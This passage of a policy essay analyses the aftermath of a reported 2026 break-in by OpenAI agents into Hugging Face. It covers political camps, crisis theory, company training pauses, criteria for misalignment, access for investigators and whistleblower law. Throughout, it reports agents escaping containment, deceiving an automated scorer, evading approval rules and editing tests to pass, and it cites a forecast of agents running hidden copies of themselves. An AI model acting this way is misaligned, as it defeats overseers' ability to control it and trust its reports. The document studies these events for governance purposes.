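The senators' disagreement about China did not follow party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, had much the same worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents run loose.

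### Five camps

The main disagreements are between five loose camps. Several include both Democrats and Republicans, and some people belong to more than one. The explanations below are paraphrases that each camp's members would probably accept.

| Camp | How its members would explain the July break-in | People close to this view |
|---|---|---|
| Populists | Rich companies gambled with everyone else's security to make money, and politicians who wanted their donations let them. | Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer on the right; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar on the left |
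| National-security hawks | A company failed to secure powerful hacking tools. A hostile state could steal such tools or build its own, so the country needs both safeguards and a lead over China. | Joni Ernst and, on China, Gary Peters |
| Advocates of fast development | Engineers left a gap in a test network and then fixed it. New technology always has faults, and defenders need better AI to keep up with attackers. | David Sacks and, on slowing down, Donald Trump |
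| Safety advocates | Training taught the models to reach their goals by forbidden means. Nobody can reliably prevent this yet, and stronger models could do far more damage. | Marius Hobbhahn, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra |
| Critics of "rogue AI" | Managers chose to run dangerous software with weak safeguards. Talk of rogue agents makes their decisions look like the machine's. | Hannes Cools and several technology-policy writers |

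The explanation for advocates of fast development is the most speculative, because Sacks and Trump have mostly argued about competition with China, not about what caused the break-in.

Populists agree on whom to blame, but they may not agree for long on the remedy. Bannon described himself as "anti-administrative state" and asked for "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department with the power to stop AI projects. Bannon also called AI a national security threat, so he could side with the hawks if the debate turned to China.

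*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators risk building OpenAI's defence for the company if they concentrate on how the models behaved rather than on how managers designed and ran the test. This worry is reasonable, given the limits OpenAI set on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

The worry is less convincing when applied to public opinion, because Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed a careless developer even when the AI had chosen the crime. Evidence that models misbehave can also help show that a company should have foreseen the harm. Safety advocates and these critics could agree on most of the facts about July and still disagree about whether better management would be enough. Hobbhahn thinks it would not be, because models are improving faster than the tools for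 monitoring and controlling them.

### Have the explanations become partisan?

The parties have not differed much on AI so far. The gaps between them in the polls are about five percentage points, neither has a clear advantage on the issue, and people in both have attacked the same companies. But nobody seems to have polled the two parties on the cause of an incident, and their agreement that AI is moving too fast might not extend to a particular disaster.

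The most likely way for this to change is for a president to adopt one explanation. If Trump blamed China for the next incident, many Republicans would probably believe him and many Democrats would not. Experts who had studied the agents' logs might then have little influence on either group. The reverse could happen if a Democratic president blamed AI companies.

Campaign donations could also lead people to associate companies with a party. OpenAI's president is a large donor to a committee that supports Trump, although the company itself is not a Republican organisation. Democrats who accuse OpenAI of negligence can now attack Trump at the same time, as Casar did. Republicans who dislike the company might become more reluctant to join in if they saw the accusation as an attack on their own side. The reverse would apply to companies that gave heavily to Democrats.

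A third possibility is an incident in which officials from one party were clearly in charge. Suppose the hospital whose AI agent deleted six weeks of appointments belonged to a state with a Democratic governor, and federal testers under a Republican president had approved the model. Republicans would have reason to blame the state for switching off the backup alarm, Democrats would have reason to blame the federal testers, and both could be partly right. Neither side would need to know why the agent had evaded the approval rule to make its case, and politicians would have little to gain from finding out.

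## Could safety advocates get their explanation accepted?

Many AI safety advocates want people to see the July break-in as misalignment because they fear that stronger models with the same tendencies could do irreversible harm. Success could mean that experts accept this explanation, that the public and officials accept it, or that companies and governments adopt the remedies advocates want.

| Kind of success | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
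|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | People who know the evidence agree that the models' own tendencies were an important cause. | Fairly advanced. OpenAI and outside investigators such as Ajeya Cotra call the behaviour misaligned, but some security experts care more about the failed containment. |
| Public and official acceptance | Voters, legislators and judges give the same explanation. | Unknown for the public, since nobody seems to have polled people on the cause. Officials disagree. |
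| Adoption of remedies | Companies or governments change how developers train models, or limit how fast they advance. | Partial. Companies have made voluntary changes, but Congress has not passed any of the bills to limit development. |

Any of these can happen without the others. A company that fears lawsuits might check whether its training rewards cheating, whatever its managers think about misalignment. If the public believed AI agents were out of control, it might demand better AI to fight them, which could speed up the development that advocates want to slow.

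### How critics use a crisis

In *Crisis exploitation*, the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) compared 15 cases in which governments and their critics fought over how to interpret a crisis. They define "crisis exploitation" as deliberate attempts to use a crisis to change how much support leaders and policies have. The term covers attempts by sincere critics as well as cynical ones.

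They describe two contests. The first is over how significant the event was and what caused it. Some people call it an unfortunate accident that requires no change, others see a serious threat to arrangements worth defending, and critics see proof that existing policy was flawed and a chance to replace it. The second is over responsibility. Critics try to blame particular leaders or institutions, who can accept the blame, deny it or spread it around.

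All three views of an incident's significance appeared after the July break-in. OpenAI's phrase "outlier scenario" made it sound like an accident, although the company also changed its practices. David Sacks defended light regulation as necessary for competing with China. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar saw the break-in as a reason to ban superintelligence.

According to the theory, critics do better when the cause lies inside the institution they are criticising, when its leaders have been in charge too long to blame their predecessors, and when politicians rather than an expert commission run the inquiry. OpenAI's critics had the first two advantages. The agents and the network they escaped from were OpenAI's, and Sam Altman has run the company for years. The critics had the third advantage only partly. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing, but experts whose questions OpenAI had approved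 carried out the most detailed outside investigation.

The theory concerns governments, which are held responsible for both a disaster and the policy that allowed it. In the July case, the obvious culprit was a private company, while Congress and the president were responsible for the lack of regulation. Critics could therefore win the contest over responsibility, and OpenAI could pay a large penalty, without any change in policy on AI development.

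Governments often survive a crisis with their policies intact. In *From Crisis to Reform?*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) warn that people who expect crises to bring reform "should not be too optimistic". They argue that the prospects for reform depend partly on whose account of the crisis becomes dominant. Getting their explanation accepted should therefore help safety advocates, but it doesn't guarantee the policy change they want.

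### Why a warning shot might fail

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that an AI disaster would bring people to their senses. They wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want to halt development of the most advanced AI.

Safety advocates argue, among other things, that nobody can properly investigate a model's failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Developers train AI models rather than designing them part by part, so they respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

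The investigations of 2026 went further than this argument suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic each found that the way they trained their models may have contributed. But neither company found anything as definite as a damaged wire, and OpenAI still disagrees with outside investigators about its agents' goals. Opponents of regulation can use that uncertainty to argue that nobody has proved misalignment.

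Companies also give the first account of their own incidents, and it can mislead even specialists. Cotra wrote in August that she had begun her investigation with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the attack. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and that they wanted the answers to their tasks, but she later rejected both assumptions. Few legislators will spend six days studying the evidence, so many will probably remember the July account.

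Fixing the visible flaw can also satisfy the demand for action. A company can patch a server within days and announce it, and officials can cite the patch as evidence that somebody responded. Evidence that a model's tendencies have changed takes much longer to gather and is harder to explain.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was always bad people, and that this makes it urgent to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

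Other advocates of a halt have listed conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. Among other things, people have to notice it, be surprised by it and attribute it to AI. It also has to make them hostile to further AI development rather than keener on it. The July break-in met some of these conditions well. It surprised even people who study such risks, and nobody now disputes that AI agents carried it out.

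The Hugging Face attack had much less effect on ordinary people. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession. The Hugging Face attack was technically more remarkable than either, but it caused no fuel shortage.

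The hostility condition is also a problem, because a natural response to agents that can hack is to buy other agents for defense. OpenAI's own report recommended this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 they found that such research was continuing with few restrictions around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect the issue may have become harder to address because it is now more political.

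The comparison is worrying for safety advocates because the cause was uncertain. Advocates of tighter controls had a plausible explanation for millions of deaths and still could not get a ban. The July break-in killed nobody, but its cause is much better documented, so the comparison doesn't show that safety advocates will fail too.

### Why one might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But this approach works equally well for people with bad ideas, which makes it an uncomfortable model for anyone who cares about accurate explanations.

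A better reason for optimism is that the July break-in was harder than most incidents to blame on somebody else. No malicious user ordered it, so the usual argument that people are the real danger doesn't apply. OpenAI also said that its models were misaligned, even though it had the strongest motive to deny it.

The details also make it hard to dismiss the agents as tools that took their instructions too literally. Cotra describes agents that agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn about the scorer, and several ended their runs early as a result. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would not do this. OpenAI's training in collaboration may explain it, but then the training still produced behavior that nobody at the company wanted.

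Cotra considers the attack far more severe than any previous publicly documented misalignment incident. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. This is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. She also made a more specific forecast that within six months, by around the end of February 2027, the best agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company.

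She is only partly optimistic. She thinks the evidence was clear this time because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide it from people. Future agents might conceal their behavior better, and companies might hide the problem without fixing it. If she is right, advocates have unusually good evidence now but may have weaker evidence later, when the danger is greater.

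Some people did change their minds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that many had "grown far more alarmed" as they learned about the attack. His readers tend to worry about AI already, so this is weak evidence about the general public. Altman is a more interesting case because he has long favoured fast development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said AI companies might have to pace development.

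More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the letter was a response to the wave of incidents with rogue agents. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

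The letter addresses a problem that a good explanation can't solve. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so they might all keep racing even if every chief executive believed the safety advocates. Asking the government to coordinate a slowdown is sensible, but it also lets the companies endorse one without starting it themselves.

### What changed after July

AI companies changed their plans in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. Some of these changes had little to do with the break-in, so advocates can't count all of them as its effects.

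| Change | Connection to the July break-in |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. | Direct. It did this immediately after the incident. |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and tightened isolation and monitoring. | Partial. It also cited the hacking ability of a new model, Astra. |
| Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. | Indirect. It was responding to its own incidents, which it found after OpenAI's disclosure. |
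| OpenAI paused frontier training again in September. | Weak. A different model had escaped on 20 September. |
| OpenAI called for structured safety documentation during training. | Unclear. It mentioned a new era in AI, and its guidelines cover misalignment incidents. |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. | None, according to Amodei. |

The August pause is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does. One is the Hugging Face incident, and the other is early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not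 a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The policy is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) pointed out on 25 July. At the time, some experts thought the models in the break-in might already have reached that level. Perhaps Astra would have led to a pause anyway, but it is also plausible that OpenAI would have interpreted its promise more loosely if its agents had not just broken into another company.

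The reasons for a pause matter to safety advocates. Those who want slower development got some of it, partly on grounds that don't require their explanation. Altman spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new levels of capability, and the Critical threshold also measures what a model *can* do. Someone could accept both reasons while believing that models are perfectly obedient, because a criminal could misuse an obedient model.

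OpenAI's other changes did address misalignment. It said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and improve the systems that assign rewards so that they discourage unsafe behaviour. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. A company would be unlikely to use that much computing for publicity alone, though it could later cut the monitoring without asking anyone.

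In late September, OpenAI paused frontier training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects the pause to an escape on 20 September. An agent with an information-retrieval task reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later.

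This response was far better than the one in June, when staff received an alert but let the test continue. The improvement was mainly in detection. The agent had still found a way out of a network that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptably low, like those nuclear operators have to make. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which falls short of a commitment. By November it had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

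Anthropic made its first round of changes in response to its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. It adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

Amodei's essay states that the delay he announced on 30 November "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment.

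Amodei would know better than outsiders, though he also had a reason to say this less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The incidents may have influenced the decision indirectly, by making customers and investors more willing to tolerate a delay, but no public evidence shows that they did. If Amodei's account is right, the delay suggests that advocates can sometimes get a remedy without a disaster, by persuading a company's leaders in advance.

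Measured by the remedies adopted, the months after July were a modest success for safety advocates, though nearly all of these changes were voluntary and the companies chose the terms. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that people would stop paying attention as AI systems tried harder to escape, and so far that looks too pessimistic. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes growing concern in August as Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares's wider argument, that a warning shot would not stop the race, has held up better.

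### Arguing misalignment or arguing negligence

Safety advocates may not need anyone to accept the word "misalignment". They could argue that OpenAI was careless, which is easier to explain and probably easier to prove. Asking why staff let the test continue after an alert doesn't require knowing the agents' goals. Critics of the phrase "rogue AI" and populists in both parties who already distrust the companies could join such a campaign. In the experiments on blame, people held a careless developer responsible whether or not its AI had chosen to commit the crime.

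A ruling against OpenAI in California's suit could lead to some of the rules safety advocates want, such as better monitoring. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation show the extent of this overlap. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing the frontier of AI.

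Anyone who thinks AI companies are careless could support the first three. The speed limits and the pacing are harder to justify on those grounds because they would also restrict careful companies. They make most sense to someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe, or that society needs time to prepare for them.

Blaming incidents on negligence could also backfire. Suppose the next serious incident happens at a company that isolated its agents, monitored them constantly and followed every published standard. A court might find that the company had taken reasonable care, even if its model had deliberately evaded these precautions. Advocates who had spent years blaming carelessness would then have trouble explaining why anything should change.

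Cotra makes a more practical objection in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, where she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen their sandboxes, she says, but their agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motivations stay the same. The September escape gives her argument some support, although one gap in a filter doesn't show that containment must fail in the long run. Better containment also gives alignment researchers time they need.

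The two arguments can be combined, as in California's complaint, which uses evidence of misalignment to show carelessness. The public then needs to believe only that the models misbehave, which OpenAI has admitted. This approach suits advocates who mainly want better precautions. It is riskier for those who want a halt, like Yudkowsky and Soares, because it implies that a sufficiently careful company could keep developing AI. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices developers make.

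The difference matters for what a company does with a model that has misbehaved. After the September escape, an inquiry into negligence might have praised OpenAI for its quick alert, told it to fix the filter and let the training resume. OpenAI fixed the filter but also abandoned the training run. The model had escaped even though the run already penalised this kind of escape, so the company decided to start a new run with more alignment measures.

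## What could safety advocates prepare before the next incident?

When a model escaped in September, OpenAI's staff had the records they needed to decide that repairing a filter was not enough. Safety advocates outside the company had to wait for its account. They would be better prepared next time if they had already arranged to get evidence and decided what they would conclude from it.

Some advocates recommend having an explanation, a policy proposal and trusted speakers ready within 72 hours of an incident, because the first plausible explanation of a crisis tends to stick. This may work for publicity, but explaining an incident that early risks getting the cause wrong. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave first accounts of the 2026 incidents that later evidence overturned or seriously challenged.

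### Predictions that can fail

A prediction published before an incident is good evidence afterwards only if it has a date, a probability and a clear test, and if misalignment would make it more likely to come true than a bug or misuse would. "An AI agent will cause a serious incident in 2027" fails the last condition because any of the five causes could make it come true. A better prediction would be that by the end of 2027 an outside laboratory will find a commercial agent evading an approval rule in at least 10 percent of runs, when the software running the agent works correctly and nobody is attacking it.

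Anyone can then score the forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25, so people have a reason to ignore an advocate's next forecast if their average over many forecasts is worse than that.

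Predictions are easy to publish, though being wrong is embarrassing. They can also be hard to check. Ajeya Cotra's forecast that agents will soon be able to keep secret copies of themselves running inside an AI company includes a date, but outsiders may need the company's help to find out whether it came true.

### Criteria for calling it misalignment

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, contains the best-developed scheme for judging such events. The scheme adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (an emergency in which controls no longer work).

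The July break-in would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents concealed their actions and did measurable harm, which suggests Level 4. However, Ritika Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and Hugging Face's staff did lock the agents out.

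The levels also measure how serious and widespread a problem is, not what caused it. Stix and colleagues' scheme has the same limitation, because it grades loss of control by severity and persistence, as "deviation", "bounded" or "strict". Advocates would need separate criteria for the cause.

Safety advocates could start from a definition of misalignment that a developer has already accepted. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that a model is misaligned when it "pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries". OpenAI could hardly call this an activist's definition, but it is too broad to use alone, because almost any harmful malfunction violates somebody's intent.

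Advocates could adopt a stricter standard and call an event *confirmed* misalignment only if the agent had been given the rule it broke, the behaviour recurred after investigators removed any attacker and repaired any fault, and somebody other than the developer had checked both findings. The July break-in meets the first condition but doesn't fully meet the others, because no outsider can rerun the main model. Under this standard, advocates would have to call it *probable* misalignment, a less dramatic claim that is easier to defend.

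It would help to write the criteria with security engineers who doubt that misalignment matters much, though they may have blind spots too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists root causes for investigators, including poisoned data, hidden backdoors and prompt injection. It sensibly adds a "benign" category for cases where nobody attacked and the model was working faithfully. But that category seems to be the closest fit for a model that breaks its own rules, and few people would call the July agents benign.

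### Access for outside investigators

An access agreement would settle the terms of an investigation before anyone had something to hide. It could name the investigators, set deadlines, let them interview staff and run the model, and limit what the company may redact. METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate their access to OpenAI after the break-in, and the agreed scope did not cover questions about managers' decisions.

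Senator Richard Blumenthal raised two further problems in a letter published on 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and he asked whether METR and Redwood had received data about them. An agreement should therefore cover activity outside the company's network. He also noted that OpenAI had described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". If investigators can learn less from a model's reasoning text, the right to run the model becomes more important.

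Companies have to give up some secrecy, and advocates can't force them to sign. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator with powers like the National Transportation Safety Board's. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they would limit its investigations to incidents that meet clear criteria, protect some confidential information and give one agency priority so that a company doesn't face several inquiries at once. CSET has also proposed an independent agency.

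In a smaller step, California has passed a law requiring a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI supported the bill. The next serious incident may well happen before the registry is set up.

### Keeping the logs and the weights

Logs can expire before anyone knows they matter. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. The paper also recommends saving as much as possible of an agent's context, all the text available to the model when it acts. A malicious instruction may appear there only briefly.

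*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds a related gap in the Act, which forbids altering a system before telling the authorities but doesn't specify what records an inquiry into causes should use. Advocates could draft a list of these records: the full context, every tool call, every change to the agent's memory, every task it handed to another agent, and an untouched copy of the weights. Investigators could compare that copy with a known good version to check whether somebody had tampered with the model.

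Storage costs money, but privacy is the harder problem. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even from records that a company has disguised or aggregated. A hospital's logs would contain patients' details, so a sensible rule would be to keep full records for a short time and suspend deletion only after an incident.

Victims also need a quick way to reach whoever is running an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol that would let a victim report an interaction and have the responsible company trace it to a particular session and account. With such a system, Hugging Face might have learned within hours what it took four days to learn in July.

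### Draft laws

Legislators in a hurry tend to use what somebody has already written. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm gives the example of a cybersecurity commission that published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and the government carried out about 80 percent of the recommendations within five years. The surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act had also been proposed before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

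These examples are all successes, and gabsherm acknowledges that the proposals came from inside government. Advocates outside government may do worse. The PATRIOT Act also shows that a proposal prepared in advance can be unwise.

The outcome after the July break-in was less encouraging. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and built it on a June draft. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), already had sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers. Preparation helped the sponsors move quickly, but Congress still hasn't passed their bill.

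Semafor reported that only one AI safety bill had a realistic chance of passing before 2027, and its sponsors were still drafting it. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the sponsors, described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which sounds more like misuse than misalignment.

A draft law is more useful if it works whatever caused the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object to laws that require a report only when a developer can already recognise deception or a loss of control, since reports are supposed to help people establish whether either occurred. They suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. Lehane supports a similarly neutral trigger, under which a developer would have to notify any organisation whose security its models had bypassed without permission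 if the models then accessed, altered or destroyed protected material.

### Lawyers and insiders

Advocates could prepare for litigation by having lawyers, technical experts and possible clients ready. Within a day of an incident, the lawyers could write to the companies involved and demand that they preserve evidence. A company that received such a letter would find it hard to argue later that it hadn't expected a lawsuit. Good litigation is expensive, and a group that wasn't itself harmed may have no right to sue. LASST's case against OpenAI could help clarify that question. A patient whose treatment was delayed by an incident would be a much stronger plaintiff.

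Employees often know about a danger long before any court does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue for a federal law designed for AI companies.

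The main proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken a law. This threshold is much lower than that of California's SB 53, which requires a catastrophic risk. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found a serious weakness. A report of danger is protected only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. OpenAI could say, for example, that its staff responded to the June alert by tracing it.

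The bill covers employees and contractors but may leave out evaluators who have access without a paid contract, such as the METR and Redwood investigators. Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to copy a financial rule that makes it illegal even to impose a silencing agreement, because unenforceable agreements still frighten people.

Whistleblowers can be mistaken, or can expose trade secrets and security flaws. A protected way to report to officials with technical staff reduces both risks, because the staff can check a claim before it becomes public.

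### Speakers whom both parties trust

On 15 August Ted Lieu, a Democrat, argued for his kill switch bill in Fox News' *AI is already too powerful* (2026), which was a good way to reach Republicans. But he described a single model that broke out to find an answer key, and 11 days later the outside investigators described hundreds of agents that were mainly trying to fool a scorer. Lieu had relied on the best public account at the time. Speakers with a wide audience need someone to send them corrections, and they have to be willing to share those corrections with that audience.

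Such relationships take years and steady funding. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for safety laws, and Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, warned donors that without more money it would close within 30 days and its relationships with Congress would suffer. According to gabsherm, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI. Safety advocates can't match that number, so they might do better to regularly brief a few respected people in each party. There is little direct evidence that this would work after an AI incident.

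### A timetable for the hospital

In the hypothetical hospital incident, an agent deleted six weeks of appointments after an outsider planted an instruction. An advocate could claim more as evidence comes in.

| Time | What investigators would probably know | What an advocate could responsibly claim | What would require a retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | The agent's account deleted the records. | "An AI agent appears to have deleted these appointments. We don't know why, and everyone involved should preserve their records." | A person was using the agent's account. |
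| Thirty days | They have the planted instruction, the agent's reasoning text and the configuration error. | "The agent got round a rule that required staff approval. An outsider's instruction and a configuration error also helped cause the deletion." | The harness never showed the agent the rule. |
| One year | They have rerun the agent and compared it with other models. | "This model tends to evade approval even when nobody is attacking it, and that tendency helped cause the deletion." | Outside testers find that the behaviour disappears once engineers repair the harness. |

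The claim after thirty days describes what the agent did and leaves its motive open. Even Anthropic, which had its own models and records, took weeks to revise its explanation. If nobody has run the tests within a year, the advocate should keep to the thirty-day claim.

Advocates also need to decide beforehand how many reruns would be enough. If the agent evades approval in 60 of 200 harmless runs, that is strong evidence of a tendency. If it never does so in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that handled 1,000 such tickets a month could evade approval up to 15 times a month. But an advocate who had claimed to know of a tendency would still have to withdraw the claim, because being unable to rule out a tendency is different from knowing that there is one.

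A retraction should name the claim that was wrong and come from the people who made it, through the channels they used to make it. The advocate could still say that the hospital had silenced its backup alarm, if that remained true.

### The drone that didn't kill its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes told it to hold fire, which kept it from earning points. "It killed the operator," he said. He said that after its trainers penalised this, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

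The story matched what many safety advocates had predicted, and it spread quickly after the conference's organiser published a summary. Then Hamilton said he "misspoke". According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force said it had run no such simulation. News sites that had repeated the story had to correct it, as Jalopnik did in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

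Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that it was "far, far harder to retract a story" than to put one out. He thought people who already distrusted military AI would dismiss the correction because the event *could* have happened. Hamilton himself maintained in the correction, quoted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

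He may have been right about that, but it is a bad way to retract a claim, because if an advocate would believe the same thing whether or not the simulation took place, the simulation was never the evidence. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, responded better when he first heard the story, by asking "what actually happened?" He also knew of a real but much less frightening example, a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing.

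Asking for the test report would have exposed the mistake before anyone repeated it. After the next incident, advocates could refuse to call anything a test result until they know who ran the test and what the testers recorded.

### Is this opportunism?

Advocates who write their explanation before anybody is hurt can look like they are hoping for a disaster. A group whose donations and influence grow after incidents has a reason to exaggerate small ones. People who have already drafted a statement about misalignment may also stop investigating once they find some misalignment.

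Advocates accused of bias for preparing in advance could reply that everybody else prepares too. Lehane wrote "We intend to use it" about the opportunity to pass AI laws, which an incident caused by his own company had helped create. This explains why advocates feel they must prepare, but it doesn't answer the charge of bias.

A better option is for advocates to publish their criteria for misalignment before the next incident. Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Published criteria would limit advocates in the same way, as long as some incidents could fail to meet them and someone else decided which ones did. Advocates could still bias the results by examining only incidents that seem likely to qualify. They could reduce this bias by applying the criteria to every incident above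 a fixed level of harm, including those that look like ordinary bugs.

Safety advocates could also draft a statement for each of the five explanations. The hardest would probably be the one admitting that the incident was a simple bug and that none of their proposals would have prevented it. They should ask victims before using their stories, since a patient who missed an operation may not want their case used in an argument about AI.

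### If it turns out not to be misalignment

This ranking is a judgement about how useful each measure would be if the next incident had some other cause.

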